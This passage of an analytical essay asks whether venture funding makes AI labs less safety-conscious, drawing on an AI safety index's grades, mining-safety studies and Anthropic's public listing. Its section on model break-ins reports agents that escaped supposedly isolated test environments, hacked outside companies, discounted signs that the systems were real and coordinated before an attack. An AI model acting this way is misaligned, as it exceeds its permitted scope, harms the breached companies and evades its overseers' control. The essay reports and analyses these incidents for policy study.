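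| Company | Main source of money | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | C- |
| Meta | Its own revenue | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Outside investors | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | F |
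| Alibaba Cloud | Parent company | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | Outside investors, then SpaceX | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | At first, its founder's hedge fund | F (0.47) | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Outside investors | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

OpenAI's score is close to a grade boundary, and the institute gives it a C in its table but a C+ in its text. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people.

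A company's source of funding is almost no help in predicting its grade in the index. The five companies funded mainly by outside investors, counting xAI, average 1.36 points, while the three funded by corporate revenue (Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud) average 1.40. The investor-funded group has both the highest and the lowest score. Google DeepMind finished behind two investor-funded labs, and Meta was well behind all three.

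The reviewers made the same criticisms of labs with other kinds of funding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause when a model becomes too dangerous, though Google DeepMind and Meta have no venture investors.

Meta had a reasonable written policy on reporting problems, but the reviewers found that it was actively enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism. OpenAI used similar agreements until 2024, but evidently labs without venture capital also try to prevent criticism.

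xAI's grade fell from a D to an F between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, a period in which it became part of SpaceX. Moving from outside investors to a parent company did not improve its grade. But Musk controlled xAI before and after the move, and the company didn't answer the institute's survey this time, which may have cost it marks.

The grades give slightly more support to the argument about founders whom nobody can overrule. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg hold most of the votes in their companies, and their labs both scored below the top three. However, Google's two founders together hold about half the votes in its parent company, and Google DeepMind came third.

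### What the grades leave out

The institute warns that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure, which is a serious limitation here. An expert reading a lab's documents can see whether it has a procedure for stopping a release, but not whether a worried tester would dare to use it. The institute also can't check most of what companies tell it, and labs that publish more can earn more credit from the experts.

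Some of the indicators also give credit for the arrangements whose effects we are trying to judge. One is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so Anthropic and OpenAI can earn marks for their trust and foundation even if those bodies never stop anything. Averaging the letter grades without governance and information sharing reduces Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind from about 0.6 points to 0.4, but doesn't change the order of the top four.

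No company in the index scored above a C+ overall, and the reviewers found that none had run controlled trials on its main model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm. The index is better evidence that all the labs have weak safety practices than that any one way of funding them works.

### Models that broke into real companies

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before several labs' models broke into outside systems. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from internal systems that were supposed to be secure, and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together before their July attack on Hugging Face.

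Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which it had told its models that they were taking a hacking test in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic partly blamed the models' behaviour, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

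Labs that don't depend on investors had the same problem. In August, CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

These incidents weaken the case against venture capital more directly than the grades do, because they involve real failures rather than documents. But we can't rank the labs by their number of incidents. Nobody outside the labs knows how many tests each one ran or how carefully it searched its records, and a lab that looks harder will find more break-ins. Labs also run these tests partly to find out how dangerous a model is, so a careless lab that skipped them would have had no break-ins to report.

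Better evidence would be how long each lab took to notice a break-in, tell the victim and change its tests. If venture-funded labs were consistently slower, that would support the critics, but the labs have not published enough detail to compare them.

### A lab with venture money and nothing to sell

Unlike Google DeepMind, Safe Superintelligence has plenty of venture money and no product to ship. When it launched in June 2024, Sutskever and his co-founders said their business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Investors valued it at $32 billion the next year on those terms, so at least some venture investors are willing to fund a lab that doesn't promise early revenue.

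The investors still hope for a very large return. Those who bought shares at that valuation will make money only if the company builds something even more valuable, and the venture funds can't wait indefinitely because of their ten-year limit. The pressure to release something may have been only postponed. This will become clearer when the company needs more money for computing and investors can ask what it has achieved.

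Safe Superintelligence also looks a lot like the cash-rich drug companies. If its approach started to look unsafe, its leaders would have enough money to continue and no other product to fall back on. Sutskever has good reasons to take safety seriously, but they may not be enough to make him stop, since the drug companies' managers also had good reasons to want effective drugs.

Outsiders have very little evidence about what Safe Superintelligence is doing. The AI Safety Index mainly covers companies that have released some of the most capable models, so it gave the lab no grade. A lab that releases nothing can't harm the public through its products, but it also has no customers to discover its models' faults. The index's reviewers criticised OpenAI because staff had used a model widely inside the company before outside testing was complete. Any dangerous model at Safe Superintelligence would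 remain at that stage of internal use for as long as the lab released nothing.

### Too many differences and too few labs

The labs differ in funding, founders' beliefs, age, country, products, customers and who holds the votes. Even if each of these seven factors had only two possible values, there would be 128 combinations, and the index covers only nine labs. Almost any difference between Anthropic and Meta could explain their different grades, and some of the differences occur together. For instance, labs inside large technology companies tend to be those whose parent company already had billions of users.

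A lab's safety culture could also affect which investors fund it. Anthropic's founders worried about safety before they looked for money, and investors who disliked that could invest elsewhere. Anthropic's grade may therefore reflect its founders more than the effect of venture capital.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following one organisation through a change of owner, as Gupta and colleagues did with nursing homes. This method is harder to apply to AI labs because their work changes much more from year to year than a nursing home's does. OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, and over the following years its models became far more capable, it gained hundreds of millions of users, and new competitors appeared. Any of these changes could have made it less careful.

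The comparison still rules out the simplest versions of the claim. If venture money always made labs careless, Anthropic would be unlikely to score higher than Google DeepMind. If freedom from outside investors were enough to make a lab careful, Meta should have done better than a D+. The comparison can't rule out a smaller effect, in which venture money makes a lab somewhat less careful than it would otherwise be. A difference of 10 or 15 per cent, like those in the studies of injuries, would be too small to detect among nine labs.

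### Anthropic's new owners

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, beginning a change in ownership that researchers can follow from the start. Existing shareholders sold few of their shares in the offering, about 24 million of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's announcement (Anthropic, 2026). The venture firms therefore probably still own most of what they had, but they can now sell it easily. As they do, pension funds, index funds and members of the public will replace them.

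Sam Altman had called a public listing ill-advised for OpenAI. A private company can shelve a model without explaining a bad quarter to thousands of shareholders, but OpenAI still faces pressure from its private investors. Amazon's extra $35 billion depends on either a listing or the technological milestone, so the longer Altman puts off a listing, the more the money depends on reaching the milestone.

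### The case that listing adds pressure

Coal mines provide some of the most direct evidence that public shareholders make work more dangerous. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) used government records on 4,257 US mines to compare the same mines before and after a listed company bought them or their owner went public. Miners produced 13.2 per cent more coal per hour under listed owners. But safety violations that were unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57 per cent, and deaths rose about fourfold relative to the average for all the mines.

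Managers at listed companies seem to have taken more of the risks that usually cause no harm, but the most obvious dangers did not increase. Critics fear that AI labs will likewise fix the faults customers complain about and neglect precautions against unlikely disasters.

All of the increase came in years when the price of coal was falling. Gilje and Wittry think that scattered shareholders couldn't tell whether poor results came from low prices or bad management, so managers who feared for their jobs pushed harder for output. If they are right, going public may make little difference to Anthropic while it is growing quickly. Anthropic said its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twelve times what it had been a year earlier. It can't grow that fast for long, and the pressure on its managers is likely to be greatest when growth first disappoints investors.

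The founders' majority of votes should weaken this effect at Anthropic but doesn't remove it. A falling share price would make raising money more expensive and make it harder to keep staff paid partly in shares. It could also hurt other labs, since investors treat Anthropic as a guide to the industry. ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026) called the debut a big test for the AI industry and the US stock market.

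### The case that listing adds discipline

Listed companies must publish regular accounts, and analysts have a professional interest in finding their problems. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries. The link was stronger at companies with weak internal oversight and in industries with few union members. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on investor calls when more analysts took part.

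This seems to conflict with Cohn and colleagues' finding that injuries fell most after buyouts of companies that many analysts had covered. Both findings could be true if analysts encourage safety in ordinary times but make managers desperate when they are about to miss a forecast. Larger and better-run companies may also attract more analysts, so the analysts might not be the reason for these companies' good safety records.

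The evidence for disclosure is better. Gilje and Wittry describe a study of a 2010 US law that made listed mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports. Their mines became safer and less productive. The owners apparently gave up some output once investors could see the records, and supporters of disclosure hope AI labs will respond in the same way.

The mines had standard figures to disclose, such as injuries and violations, but AI labs have no agreed way to count dangerous behaviour by their models or releases that went ahead despite a warning. An investor can read Anthropic's long list of risks and still not know whether the company is more careful this year than last. Disclosure will probably discipline labs only if someone creates standard figures and requires every lab to use them.

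Regulators may matter more once a lab is publicly traded. When the government moved mine inspectors' offices further away, violations rose at mines with publicly traded owners but not at those with private ones. Gilje and Wittry suggest that private owners with local ties cared about their workers whether or not an inspector was nearby. Anthropic's founders may have similar personal reasons to be careful, but inspections would make its safety depend less on those reasons.

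### What to watch until the end of 2028

| What to watch | A sign of more pressure | A sign of more discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly results | It releases models early when revenue is close to analysts' forecasts | It delays a finished model and misses a forecast as a result |
| The first sharp slowdown in its growth | It shortens tests or cuts safety staff | It protects the safety budget while cutting other spending |
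| Its regular reports on its models' risks | They become vaguer or arrive late | They include figures that investors can compare over time |
| Sales by venture firms and employees | Large sales come shortly before bad safety news | New long-term shareholders ask for stronger safeguards |
| The AI Safety Index | Anthropic's grades fall compared with Google DeepMind's | They rise compared with Google DeepMind's |
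| A public offering by OpenAI | It first asks to weaken its safety committee | It keeps the committee's powers and accepts a lower price |

Google DeepMind is a useful comparison for Anthropic because its owner isn't changing. If both labs become less careful, competition is a more likely cause than Anthropic's new shareholders. If only Anthropic does, there is stronger evidence that the shareholders are the cause, though a change at one lab could still be a coincidence.

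New rules could make these signs harder to interpret. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A White House task force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. If one becomes law, every lab may become more careful at once, and Anthropic's shareholders would not be the cause.
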